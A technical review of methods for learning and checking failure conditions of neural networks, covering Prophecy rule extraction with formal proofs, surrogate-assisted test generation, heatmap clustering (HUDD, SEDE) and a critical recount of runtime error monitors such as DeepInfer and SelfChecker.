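| Input (x1, x2) | First neuron | Second neuron | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
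| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The path with both neurons on contains one input of each kind, so Prophecy discards it. The path with the first neuron on and the second off is pure, so it becomes the rule for class 1, with a support of two. In terms of the inputs, the rule is x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. A short calculation with the remaining weights shows that the network predicts class 1 for every such input.

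On/off patterns are too coarse for many failure sets. In the example network that computes |x1 − x2|, they show only which input is larger. The half of the unit square where x1 is larger contains both failures and acceptable inputs, so with enough data no on/off rule for failure is pure. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool that can compare a neuron's value with any number. The rule "the first neuron is above 0.5" then describes the lower right triangle exactly.

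But the tree must choose its threshold from the samples it has. Suppose failures begin when the neuron's value reaches 0.5, but the highest value in the data without a failure is 0.44 and the lowest with one is 0.52. A standard tree puts the threshold halfway between them, at 0.48. The rule is pure on the data, yet inputs that give the neuron a value between 0.48 and 0.5 meet it without failing. Only a proof or further testing can show whether a rule that is pure on the sample is also pure on other inputs.

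The 2019 paper also describes a method that uses proof at every step. It begins with one input whose output is acceptable and requires every neuron to keep the on/off state it has for that input. It then drops these requirements a layer at a time, starting at the output end, for as long as a solver can prove that the remaining ones guarantee the postcondition. When it can't drop a whole layer, it tries to drop the requirements on that layer's neurons one at a time. This takes at most one proof per layer plus one per neuron in the largest layer. The resulting region of inputs is convex but often contains little more than the starting input. The tree rules cover many more inputs and need only one call to the solver if the first proof succeeds.

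### How much of a rule the solver proves

In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues applied the tool to a network that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The network has two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. The table shows three of the rules, two describing correctly classified images of a particular digit and one describing misclassified images of any digit. "Thresholds" means that the rule compares neuron values with numbers other than zero.

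| Outcome | Neurons in the layer | Form of the rule | Support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 32 | on/off | 917 | 15.7% | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly classified as 5 | 10 | thresholds | 4,332 | 80.9% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified | 32 | thresholds | 54 | 50.3% | 80% | 30% |

Training precision is 100% for all three, because Prophecy keeps only pure paths.

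For the proof, Prophecy chooses the rule with the highest support for a given label and calls the verifier Marabou. Prophecy records the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and of every neuron in the layer, among the images that support the rule. Marabou then searches within these ranges, once for each of the nine other digits, for an input to which the network gives that digit a higher score than the intended one. If all nine searches find no such input, the network predicts the intended digit for every input within these ranges.

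If a search finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region. It fixes the neurons at the values they take for one supporting image, while the pixels keep their ranges. If the proof still fails, it also fixes the pixels. The region then contains a single image, and running the network on it proves the prediction. The procedure always ends in a proof, but the proof may cover only one image that the network had already classified. The 2019 version also narrowed a rule when its proof failed, but discarded the rule if the last attempt failed.

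Even when the proof succeeds on the first attempt, it covers less than the full rule. A condition such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6" has no upper limit, but the proved region stops at the highest value in the training data. A new image can therefore meet the rule and still lie outside the proved region, because one of its pixel or neuron values is outside the range found in the supporting images.

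The rule for the digit 5 passed on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. It applies to the last layer, which has ten neurons and appears to hold the scores of the ten digits. If so, most of the proof follows from the rule itself. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to be at most 1,778.3, so digit 5 outscores every digit except possibly 9. Neuron 9 can be as high as 2,664, so only that comparison needs further proof. The 2019 paper warned that rules from layers too close to the output may be uninteresting for this reason.

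The rule for the digit 2 comes from the earlier layer and was harder to prove. On the first attempt, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. This partial proof is still useful if some confusions matter more than others, because it guarantees that the network won't mistake any image in the region for one of the six excluded digits.

### Rules about errors

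The rule for misclassified images is the closest to a failure condition. It contains seven tests, two of which are redundant, and each of the other five compares one neuron's value with a fixed number. The 54 images that support the rule are about half of the network's errors on the training data, so the tree had only about 100 errors to learn from.

On the test data, precision fell from 100% to 80% and recall from 50% to 30%. For every 40 errors, the rule catches 12 and also flags three correctly classified images. The rule is a useful signal for a network that is rarely wrong, but satisfying it is far from sufficient or necessary for failure. We should expect some fall in precision, because the tree's thresholds were fitted to the training errors and Prophecy then kept only the paths that fitted perfectly.

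No solver can prove this rule, because whether the network is wrong depends on what the image really shows as well as on the network's outputs, as with the X-ray classifier. Marabou can express "the network predicts 5" as inequalities between the ten output scores, but it has no such formula for "the network is wrong."

The same limit applies to the rules for correct classification. Prophecy learned the rule for the digit 5 from correctly classified fives, but Marabou proved only that the network predicts 5 throughout the region. If the region also contains an image that people would read as a 3, the network misclassifies it, and the proof is still valid.

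Gopinath and colleagues study a network that predicts the sound level produced by an aircraft wing section. They call a prediction correct if it is within 0.192 of the true value, the network's average error on the training data. The true values for new inputs are unknown, so they instead check that the network's output for every input in the region lies within 0.192 of the range of outputs for the supporting training inputs.

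The substitute is much weaker because it limits only the range of the network's outputs, not their error. Suppose the supporting inputs have outputs between 1 and 3. The solver has to show only that all outputs in the region are between 0.808 and 3.192. The network could predict 3 for an input whose true value is 1, an error ten times the limit, and the proof would still hold.

Prophecy can also use its rules in a runtime monitor, which needs no proof. It learns rules for correct and incorrect predictions at several layers and counts how many of each a new input satisfies. The monitor labels the prediction "correct" or "incorrect" according to which count is higher, or "uncertain" if they tie. The newer version can run each input through the stored decision trees instead of searching a list of rules, which cut the time by an average of 70% on a diabetes network and two image networks.

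### From inner neurons back to inputs

Checking a rule about an inner layer requires running the network up to that layer. A monitor can do this easily, but an engineer can't tell from a condition such as "neuron 7 is at most 3.86" which pixels or sensor readings to avoid.

In principle, one can rewrite any on/off rule on an inner layer as a condition on the input. For each combination of on/off states in the earlier layers, the rule becomes a list of linear inequalities that defines a region of inputs. Gopinath and colleagues prove that the rule is equivalent to the union of these regions. The number of combinations again makes this difficult.

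Their study of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable. The network had six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the researchers had 384,221 labeled inputs. Growing the trees took 45 seconds per layer. One rule at the fifth layer, for the advisory "clear of conflict", had a support of 109,417 inputs. The four layers before it contain 200 neurons, which allow up to 2²⁰⁰ on/off combinations, although most of these cannot occur because the network has so few input variables.

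The researchers collected only the combinations that occurred for 5,532 of the supporting inputs. They obtained 3,600 separate conditions on the input and proved each one in about a minute on average, or some 60 hours of computing in total. These conditions account for 5% of the rule's support. Each covers only one or two of the 5,532 inputs on average, while the single rule at the fifth layer covers all of them.

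To make such conditions readable, the researchers calculated a box inside each region, with a lower and an upper limit for every input. One box covers intruders at distances between 31,900 and 37,976, within certain ranges of angles and speeds, for which the advisory should be "clear of conflict". They also looked for inputs that don't affect the advisory, and found that at one distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft make no difference. Experts on the system confirmed that these properties were valid and new.

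A rule on inner neurons can be useful without this translation if the network has a written specification. To prove that every input in a set A gives an acceptable output, one can prove separately that every input in A satisfies the rule and that every input satisfying the rule gives an acceptable output. For one ACAS Xu property, this two-step proof took seven minutes, while a direct proof took 31. The researchers first had to strengthen the fifth-layer rule until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For two harder properties, no single rule covered all the relevant training inputs, so they had to divide the proof further.

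### A vision-language model

In their 2025 paper, Gopinath and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP measures how well a caption fits an image, so it can classify an image by choosing the best-fitting caption. The version they used correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks. They wanted rules that separate its errors from its correct classifications.

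The experiment used all or nearly all of the 97 errors, along with 400 correctly classified images, and recorded 263,168 values per image from one layer in the 18th block of the image encoder. Recording took 262 seconds and extracting the rules took 81 seconds, so the model's size was not an obstacle to finding rules.

The best rule for errors has three conditions, and the best rule for correct classifications has six. On the training images, the error rule matched 44% of the errors and no correct classifications, while the other rule matched 92% of the correct classifications and no errors. The percentages for the test data imply 100 correctly classified images, 49 errors and the following counts.

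| Rule | Correct images that meet it | Errors that meet it | Precision | Share of its outcome in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| "Incorrect" | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 | 36.4% | 32.9% |

The rule for correct classifications is uninformative on these images, because CLIP's errors meet it as often as its correct classifications do. The rule's precision is therefore the same as that of labelling every image "correct". The rule for errors is slightly more precise than the base rate of errors, but it flagged only 11 images, so one error more or less would change its precision by nine percentage points.

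The likely cause is overfitting, meaning the tree learned accidental patterns in the training images. There were only 348 images, each with over a quarter of a million values. With so many values, a tree can find a few thresholds that separate almost any two groups of images. Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential", but the test results give little support for this.

The sample also overrepresents CLIP's errors, which make up about a third of the test images but fewer than 2% of the original 5,173. If the rule for errors flagged the same shares of errors and correct images in the full collection, only about 2% of the images it flagged would be errors.

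A second experiment used four outcomes instead of two, with separate rules for cars and trucks. The rules for correctly classified cars and correctly classified trucks each had a precision of about 59% on the test images. That is well above the base rate of 34%, but CLIP's own answer may predict these outcomes better. If CLIP chose only between "car" and "truck", it labelled 78 of the test images "car", and 50 of those (64%) were correctly classified cars. The corresponding figure for trucks is 70%. The two rules for errors flagged 12 images, four of them correctly, compared with about two expected by chance.

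## Can failure conditions be learned from failing tests?

Prophecy's decision trees need access to a network's neurons. A rule learner can also work without that access, using only a list of inputs and whether each run passed or failed. This works for any system that can be run, including a complete product that contains a network. The rules refer directly to the inputs, so nobody has to translate them back from an inner layer. But they are based only on the tests, and no solver checks them.

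### Run, label, learn, repeat

A tester runs the system on random inputs, labels each run as a pass or a failure, and trains a rule learner on the results. Further tests near the boundary between the two refine the rules. For the example network that computes |x1 − x2|, 200 random points contain about 50 failures. A learner that can only compare x1 and x2 with fixed numbers has to cover the failure triangles with boxes. If the tester adds x1 − x2 as a feature, the learner can describe the lower right triangle with a single threshold.

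When each test takes minutes to run, testing time limits how many can be run. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of using that limited time. Their method needs a score F for each test. F is negative if the test fails and zero or positive if it passes, and it is further from zero the clearer the outcome is. For the example network, F could be 0.5 − f.

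The tool uses half of the testing budget to build an initial set of tests. If one outcome is rare among the random tests, the tool adds inputs on the lines between neighbouring tests with that outcome and runs the system on them to obtain their true scores. Jodat and colleagues tried two strategies for the other half of the budget.

Boundary-guided generation runs every test but concentrates the tests near the boundary between passing and failing inputs. One version trains a regression tree to predict F and, on each side of zero, finds the branch whose prediction is closest to zero. It then draws new values within 5% of the thresholds on those two branches, so a threshold of 10 gives the range 9.5 to 10.5. Another version fits a straight boundary by logistic regression, generates a few random inputs, and runs the one nearest the boundary.

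Surrogate-assisted generation trains a fast model, the surrogate, to predict F and runs the real system only when the prediction is too close to zero. If the surrogate's average error is 2, a predicted score of 8 could mean a true score from 6 to 10, so the tool records a pass without running the test. A prediction of −1 could mean a score from −3 to 1, so the tool runs the system and retrains the surrogate on the result. In the example network, a surrogate with accurate predictions and a margin of 0.1 would need a real run only where x1 and x2 differ by 0.4 to 0.6, which is 20% of the square. The same number of runs would therefore yield five times as many labelled tests.

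An average error does not limit the error on any single test, so some of these labels are wrong. On 12 subjects that ran fast enough for the researchers to check, an average of 1.4% of the labels were wrong. Their tool trains seven kinds of surrogate and always uses the one with the lowest current error. Finally, RIPPER, a standard rule learner, turns the labelled tests into if-then rules.

### Accuracy on systems without learned components

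The study covered 16 requirements. Fifteen belong to five models of control software from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, including an autopilot with three requirements and a numerical integrator with nine. The last belongs to a traffic shaper, which divides a network's bandwidth among eight classes of data to keep video calls from freezing. Jodat and colleagues use machine learning only in the testing tool. They describe no learned component in any of the tested systems and state that their work does not concern deep learning models.

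They scored the rules on fresh random tests. The table gives averages over the 16 requirements, with a failure as the outcome to predict.

| How the tool generated tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-assisted | 72% | 88% |
| Boundary-guided, regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary-guided, logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 57% | 83% |

The rules learned with surrogates classified 83% of the fresh tests correctly and were significantly more accurate than the rules from random testing on 14 of the 16 requirements. Surrogates mainly improved precision, since random testing already gave a recall of 83%. Even the best rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for failure, since more than a quarter of the tests they flag as failures pass, and they miss about one failure in eight.

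The researchers also compared their method with Alhazen on the four slowest subjects. Alhazen is an earlier tool for inputs defined by a grammar, so they adapted it to numeric inputs. Decision trees trained on the surrogate-assisted tests had 76% precision and 85% recall, compared with 73% and 83% for Alhazen.

The choice of subjects favours all of these methods. The benchmark had eleven models, and the researchers dropped six because their requirements either never failed or failed on every test. The recall figures therefore come from systems that fail often enough for tests to find the failures. These systems also take short lists of numerical inputs, unlike an image classifier.

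### Failures that come from invalid inputs

Some test failures do not indicate a fault in the system. One requirement for an autopilot is that the aircraft reach the desired altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. The tool learned that the autopilot fails if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot keeps the throttle at 0.1 or less and the pitch wheel at −28 or less, which points the nose down. The aircraft's handbook says that a climb requires a high throttle and a nose that does not point down, so the autopilot cannot meet the requirement in these tests. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious. The learned rule identifies a precondition missing from the requirement.

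To find candidates, they kept only rules with 100% confidence, meaning that every test in the data that met the rule was labeled "fail". This left 56 rules for the autopilot and seven for the traffic shaper. Using the handbook, they confirmed that 47 of the autopilot rules were spurious. The other nine may describe real faults or further missing preconditions, but the researchers could not tell which. The pass and fail labels don't distinguish the two cases, so this step always needs a person or a document.

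A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules for the traffic shaper. Six set limits close to thresholds he already knew. The seventh was new to him: call quality collapses when the combined traffic in classes 5, 6 and 7 exceeds 75% of their combined maximum. The source code confirmed that these three classes have priority over the rest. RIPPER could find this rule only because the researchers had included sums of traffic across classes as features, much as x1 − x2 helps in the example network.

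None of the 47 confirmed rules for the autopilot and only two of the seven for the traffic shaper could be learned from the initial tests alone. The later surrogate-assisted tests were therefore necessary, at least for rules this strict.

### Rules and slices for a model's errors

If a learned component takes a table of features as input, the labelled test set can replace the generated tests. One adds a column recording whether the model was right about each row, then trains a rule learner to predict that column. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) cites *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models Using Rule Induction* (Cito et al., 2021) among its works on rule learning. A rule for the diabetes network might combine limits on age and blood glucose, which a doctor could check against a patient's record.

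Slice discovery has the more modest aim of finding subgroups, or slices, where the error rate is unusually high. Suppose a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 test inputs, and a slice of 200 inputs contains 40 of them. The error rate in the slice is 20%, four times the overall rate, so the slice is a good place to collect more training data. But it is a poor failure condition, because its precision is 20% and its recall is 8%.

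Some slices have no short description in terms of recorded features, so a person or a language model has to describe them in words, such as "photographs taken at dusk". That description may fit a different set of photographs from those in the original slice. Testing it requires measuring the error rate on new photographs that fit the description, because the original slice was selected for its high error rate.

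### Grouping failing images by heatmap

Images have no features that a rule learner can use directly, so Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, group the failing images first. They worked with IEE, which supplies sensors that monitor car drivers. Their tool, HUDD, computes heatmaps for every test image that the network got wrong. These heatmaps record how much each neuron contributed to the output. To compute them, HUDD passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution.

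HUDD treats two images as similar if their heatmaps are close. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters, choosing the number of clusters and the network layer that give tight groups. Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster and try to name what they share. Among the gaze detector's errors, one cluster showed closed eyes and another showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no output class. These errors need a change to the specification, and more training images would not help.

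HUDD puts every failing image in a cluster, so the clusters cover all the observed failures. For three networks, the researchers could also check whether the clusters correspond to causes, because a simulator had generated the images and recorded its settings. Before looking at the clusters, they listed values of these settings at which they expected errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all errors, and if its average in the cluster was close to a listed value. For gaze direction, 13 of 15 clusters passed, compared with 8 of 14 for closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head pose. In the two head-pose clusters that did not pass, the faces showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images and which no setting recorded.

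The criterion for "close" is generous. The borders between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as close if it is within a quarter of that distance from a border, so half of all gaze angles qualify. The criterion is also applied only to failures. The simulator spreads gaze angles evenly, so about half of the 132,630 test images have an angle close to a border. Even if all 5,371 errors were among these images, the network would still classify about 92% of them correctly. A property that failing images share can therefore be nearly necessary for failure but far from sufficient.

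HUDD also uses the clusters for retraining. It picks the images nearest to the clusters from a new unlabelled set, and people label only these. The table compares the result with the better of two alternatives, both of which label the same number of randomly chosen images.

| Task | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
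| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

The largest gain is 30 percentage points, but selecting images at random achieves nearly all of it. HUDD improves on random selection by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Even these figures may overstate its advantage, because HUDD selects images that resemble errors in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues measured the final accuracy on that same test set. Measuring accuracy on a new test set would show how much of the advantage remains.

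### From clusters to head angles

An engineer who looks through a cluster may notice that the heads are turned but miss that the light also comes from one side. A later tool, SEDE, replaces this inspection with rules about a simulator's settings. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, apply it to failures on real photographs. These have no simulator settings, so SEDE has to find simulated images that the network processes in a similar way.

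For each HUDD cluster, it runs three searches with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best settings found so far:

1. Find varied simulated images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster.
2. Near each of these, find an image in the cluster on which the network fails.
3. Near each failing image, find one that the network handles correctly.

A rule learner uses the pairs of similar images with opposite outcomes to find the boundary between failing and correct inputs. In one example for head pose, the rules predict an error if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees and a correct output if the angle is below 13.34 degrees. Between these angles, the prediction depends mainly on how far the head is tilted. For every setting that the rules leave out, SEDE then adds the range found in the failing images. For example, if the person looks upwards in all the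 failing images, the final condition includes that, even if the person also looks upwards in nearby correct images. The searches take 80 hours on average with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

The researchers tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one that locates landmarks on a face. HUDD had produced 31 clusters of failing photographs, and SEDE found matching simulated images for 27 of them. A second search found failing images for 26 of those, or 84% of all 31 clusters. The share of failing photographs covered may be higher or lower because clusters differ in size. The researchers suspect that the second search failed for one cluster because the simulator cannot draw jewellery.

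Fahmy and colleagues report that accuracy drops by up to 80% in the regions the rules describe, and that retraining on simulated images from these regions raises accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The drop in accuracy is better evidence for a failure condition than a property that failing inputs share, because it also counts the inputs in the region that succeed. However, both figures are the best results, so the typical effect is smaller.

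The head-pose photographs also come from only two people, one for training and the other for testing. All the real failures of these two networks are therefore on one face, and the photographs alone can't show whether the same head angles cause failures for other drivers. Simulated images vary the face, but the networks behave differently on them. One head-pose network was right on 87% of simulated test images and 52% of photographs, while the landmark network was right on 43% of simulated images and 80% of photographs. A rule that holds in the simulator therefore still needs to be tested on photographs of new people.

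Using such a rule as a runtime monitor is harder still, because a camera image isn't labeled with the head angle. Estimating that angle is the head-pose network's task, so the monitor would need a second sensor or would repeat the network's mistakes. The rules are easier to use during design, because engineers don't need to measure head angles while the car is moving. They can estimate how often drivers turn their heads beyond 50 degrees and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

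### What a run of failures supports

Suppose a tester fixes a region, draws 50 independent random inputs from it, and all 50 fail. The lower 95% confidence bound on the region's failure rate is the rate p at which 50 failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

p⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

The tests therefore support a failure rate of at least about 94%, but they don't establish that it is 100%. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take 299 consecutive failures.

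This calculation doesn't apply to the 100% confidence of the autopilot and traffic rules. The learner chose those rules because they fitted the tests, the tool had not drawn all the tests independently, and a surrogate had predicted some of the labels. Running new tests on inputs that satisfy each rule would fix this in a reasonable amount of time. At half a minute per run, 50 tests for each of the 56 autopilot rules would take about 23 hours.

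Searching through many candidates makes chance findings likely. Suppose a component fails on 30% of inputs in every region, and a search runs five tests in each of 1,000 regions. The probability that all five tests in a region fail is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the search will return, on average, two or three rules that look perfect only by chance. If a region is tested 50 times and every test fails, the 95% lower confidence bound on its failure rate is 94% when considered alone, but 82% when the bounds must hold for all 1,000 regions at once.

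The published studies involve searches of this kind. For the traffic shaper, Jodat and colleagues tried 248 sets of features and kept the two that gave an accuracy above 80%. By one measure in the HUDD study, a cluster succeeded if at least one setting varied at most half as much within it as among all errors. The landmark network had 54 settings and about 22 images per cluster. If the settings were independent and normally distributed, roughly four in five random groups of that size would succeed. Real landmarks move together, which lowers this figure, but the study's 96% success rate is still less impressive than it looks.

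Rare failures cause the opposite problem, because the sample may contain none of them. If one input in 1,000 triggers a particular failure, 1,000 random tests miss it with a probability of 37%. Testing near the boundary does not help until a test has found the failure. A surrogate can make matters worse. If it was trained without any example of the failure, it may confidently predict that the failing inputs will pass, and the tool then never runs the system on them.

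## How well do inferred conditions predict failure on new inputs?

A condition that fits the data it was inferred from may not hold on other data, so a fair test of a monitor needs labelled inputs that were not used to build it. Researchers have published such tests for three tools that use a trained network's internal values. DeepInfer compares each input feature with a bound calculated from the weights, Prophecy applies rules learned from neuron values, and SelfChecker compares a new input's neuron values with those of the training data.

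### DeepInfer's own evaluation

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about a diabetes patient, a house, a bank customer or a loan applicant. They report a correlation of 0.88 between broken bounds and wrong predictions. This appears to compare whole networks, using the total number of broken bounds and the total number of errors in each network's test set, since the published totals give almost the same value, 0.89. If so, the correlation doesn't show that an individual input which breaks its bounds is likely to be misclassified.

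The 12 bank networks had 2,116 test inputs each, and the other 17 networks had between 153 and 292. A larger test set produces more broken bounds and more errors even if the two are unrelated. Among the bank networks, which all had the same number of inputs and features, the correlation between broken bounds and errors is −0.38, so networks with more broken bounds tended to make slightly fewer errors. Test set size can also explain the paper's other correlation, 0.98 between satisfied bounds and correct predictions.

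The paper's main accuracy figures are averages over the more accurate networks. DeepInfer reached a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. Ahmed and colleagues treat a correct prediction as the "positive" outcome, so a recall of 0.98 means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions. Recall for an alarm normally means the share of failures it catches, but under this definition a monitor that accepts everything has a recall of 1.

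DeepInfer can have high recall and a high F1 score without detecting any failures. One of the loan networks made 198 correct predictions and two wrong ones. DeepInfer accepted both wrong predictions and rejected five correct ones, so every alarm it raised was false. Its recall was still 0.97 and its F1 score 0.98, because both measures count accepted correct predictions as true positives.

Summed over all 29 networks, the published counts show that DeepInfer flagged 1,541 of 13,341 wrong predictions, a recall of 11.6% in the usual sense. It also flagged 2,200 of 15,631 correct predictions, or 14.1%. A flagged prediction was therefore slightly more likely to be correct than an accepted one.

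Even these totals are uncertain, because the published numbers conflict. The first bank network has a stated accuracy of 81.1%, but the paper counts only 1,072 of its 2,116 predictions (51%) as correct. For one diabetes network, one table shows that DeepInfer flagged 116 of 153 predictions, while another implies that it flagged none.

The recall figures for SelfChecker and DeepInfer also measure different things on six of the nine loan networks. SelfChecker's counts there add up to two positives and 198 negatives, while DeepInfer's add up to 198 positives and two negatives, so SelfChecker's recall is the share of errors it caught and DeepInfer's is the share of correct predictions it accepted. On one of these networks, both tools missed both errors, yet SelfChecker has a recall of 0 with no false alarms and DeepInfer has a recall of 0.97 with five.

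SelfChecker was also working outside its intended use. Its developers had evaluated it on image networks with more than eight layers and one output per class. It crashed on five of the bank networks, and Ahmed and colleagues note that it does not handle networks that end in a single output.

### SelfChecker and the effect of rare errors

SelfChecker builds on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an inner layer but outputs a wrong one. It uses kernel density estimation on the training data to estimate how each layer's values are distributed for each class. This method adds up small humps centered on the training examples, so the estimate is high where examples are crowded together. For a new input, SelfChecker finds the class with the highest estimate in each of a selected set of layers. It raises an alarm if, in most of these layers, that class differs from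 the network's prediction. It selects the layers by trying different combinations on a validation set.

According to Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, SelfChecker raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones in tests on popular image collections. How useful such an alarm is depends on how often the network is wrong. If r is the share of predictions that are wrong, t the share of errors that the monitor catches and a the share of correct predictions that it flags, then

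precision = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·a)

If a network with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 predictions, 100 are wrong and SelfChecker catches about 61 of them. It also flags about 202 of the 9,900 correct predictions, so only 23% of its alarms are for actual errors. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to other networks.

| Wrong predictions | Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms | Errors among predictions without an alarm |
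|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 77% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 88% | 9.1% |

In every row of the table, rejecting the flagged predictions removes more than half of the errors, but it discards many more correct predictions per error caught when the network is accurate. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer has to check about 35 alarms to find one error. The table holds t and a fixed as the network improves. They may get worse, since the errors that remain in a very accurate network are probably harder to detect.

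### Rerunning the tools

Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce the results for DeepInfer and SelfChecker, then compared both with Prophecy, which nobody had used for this purpose before. Two of the four authors, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, had developed Prophecy, and the team had partly rewritten the code of the other two tools, although it consulted their developers.

A rerun of DeepInfer used the data and networks that its developers had published. All the results for the diabetes and house-price networks matched the first of the two main tables in the DeepInfer paper, but many of those for the bank and loan networks did not. For most of the bank networks, even the number of correct predictions was different. In the rerun, the first bank network made 1,713 correct predictions out of 2,116, which agrees with its stated accuracy of 81% and confirms that the original count was wrong.

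The team found several causes, including that some of the published scripts left out a branch of the code and that the scripts for the loan networks read precomputed values from a file. DeepInfer's developers said they stored these values because the results varied randomly, but the team saw no such variation in its own runs. For each loan network, the rerun flagged between 50 and 152 of the 200 predictions, but only two of the 200 were wrong, so at most 4% of the flags were correct.

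The team gave up on reproducing the second table, which has the recall and F1 scores. Its counts of correct and incorrect predictions seemed reversed, and the scripts needed files that the package did not explain how to create. The package also had two folders that were supposed to contain the same networks, but the files for the third and eleventh bank networks were swapped in one folder relative to the other.

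SelfChecker was easier to check, but its developers had published only one network, which sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. In the rerun, SelfChecker caught 64.0% of the network's errors and flagged 3.0% of its correct predictions, close to the original results.

DeepInfer and SelfChecker each needed changes to run on the other's data. DeepInfer could not process images or the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw scores into class probabilities. The team changed it to infer bounds at an inner layer and skip any layers it could not handle, so on images it no longer produces a condition on the input. SelfChecker's density estimates failed on the tabular data until the team added a small correction to keep the calculation stable. Prophecy ran on both image and tabular data without changes.

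### Recounting the comparison

For the comparison, the team downloaded the four tables again and set aside a tenth of each for testing, which gave between 77 and 1,058 inputs. They do not know exactly which data DeepInfer's developers had used to train the networks, so a network may have seen some of the test inputs before. They scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

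A positive is an error by the network, so TP counts the errors caught, FP the false alarms, TN the correct predictions accepted and FN the errors missed. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect monitor, about 0 for random guessing and −1 for a monitor that is always wrong. The published averages on the tabular data are 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On the images, SelfChecker scored 0.69, DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06.

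Most of these figures appear to be wrong because they conflict with the study's list of errors, which shows that the first bank network made 202 errors on 1,058 inputs. The errors caught and missed should therefore add up to 202, but DeepInfer's row lists 597 caught and 51 missed. The 151 false alarms in that row and the 51 missed errors do add up to 202. The same pattern holds for DeepInfer and Prophecy on all 30 networks, so the evaluation code probably swapped the counts of errors caught and false alarms.

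The table gives the results after swapping them back. The tabular rows combine all 29 networks, and an "uncertain" verdict counts as an alarm, as in the study.

| Tool and data | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer, tabular | 46.7% | 47.6% | 24.5% |
| Prophecy, tabular | 47.5% | 16.6% | 48.6% |
| DeepInfer (adapted), images | 76.3% | 48.9% | 27.5% |
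| Prophecy, images | 9.5% | 1.1% | 67.1% |
| Prophecy (balanced training data), images | 72.8% | 18.8% | 48.5% |
| SelfChecker, images | 63.6% | 2.6% | 85.7% |

On the tabular data, 24.9% of all predictions were wrong, so DeepInfer's alarms were no better than flagging predictions at random. Its average MCC falls from 0.41 to about −0.05. This agrees with the totals from its developers' table and with the one-layer example, where breaking the bounds was not reliably connected with failure.

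Prophecy's average falls from 0.31 to 0.21, which makes it better than DeepInfer on this data. The exchange of counts, apparently a mistake, had hidden this advantage of the authors' own tool. Part of Prophecy's success comes from two bank networks that were wrong on half of their inputs. Without them, it caught 32% of the errors and flagged 14% of the correct predictions.

The tabular rows omit SelfChecker because its counts for those datasets have a different inconsistency. They use the same number of errors for every network trained on the same table, such as 538 for each bank network, although ten of the twelve bank networks made between 189 and 212 errors. The image counts don't have this problem.

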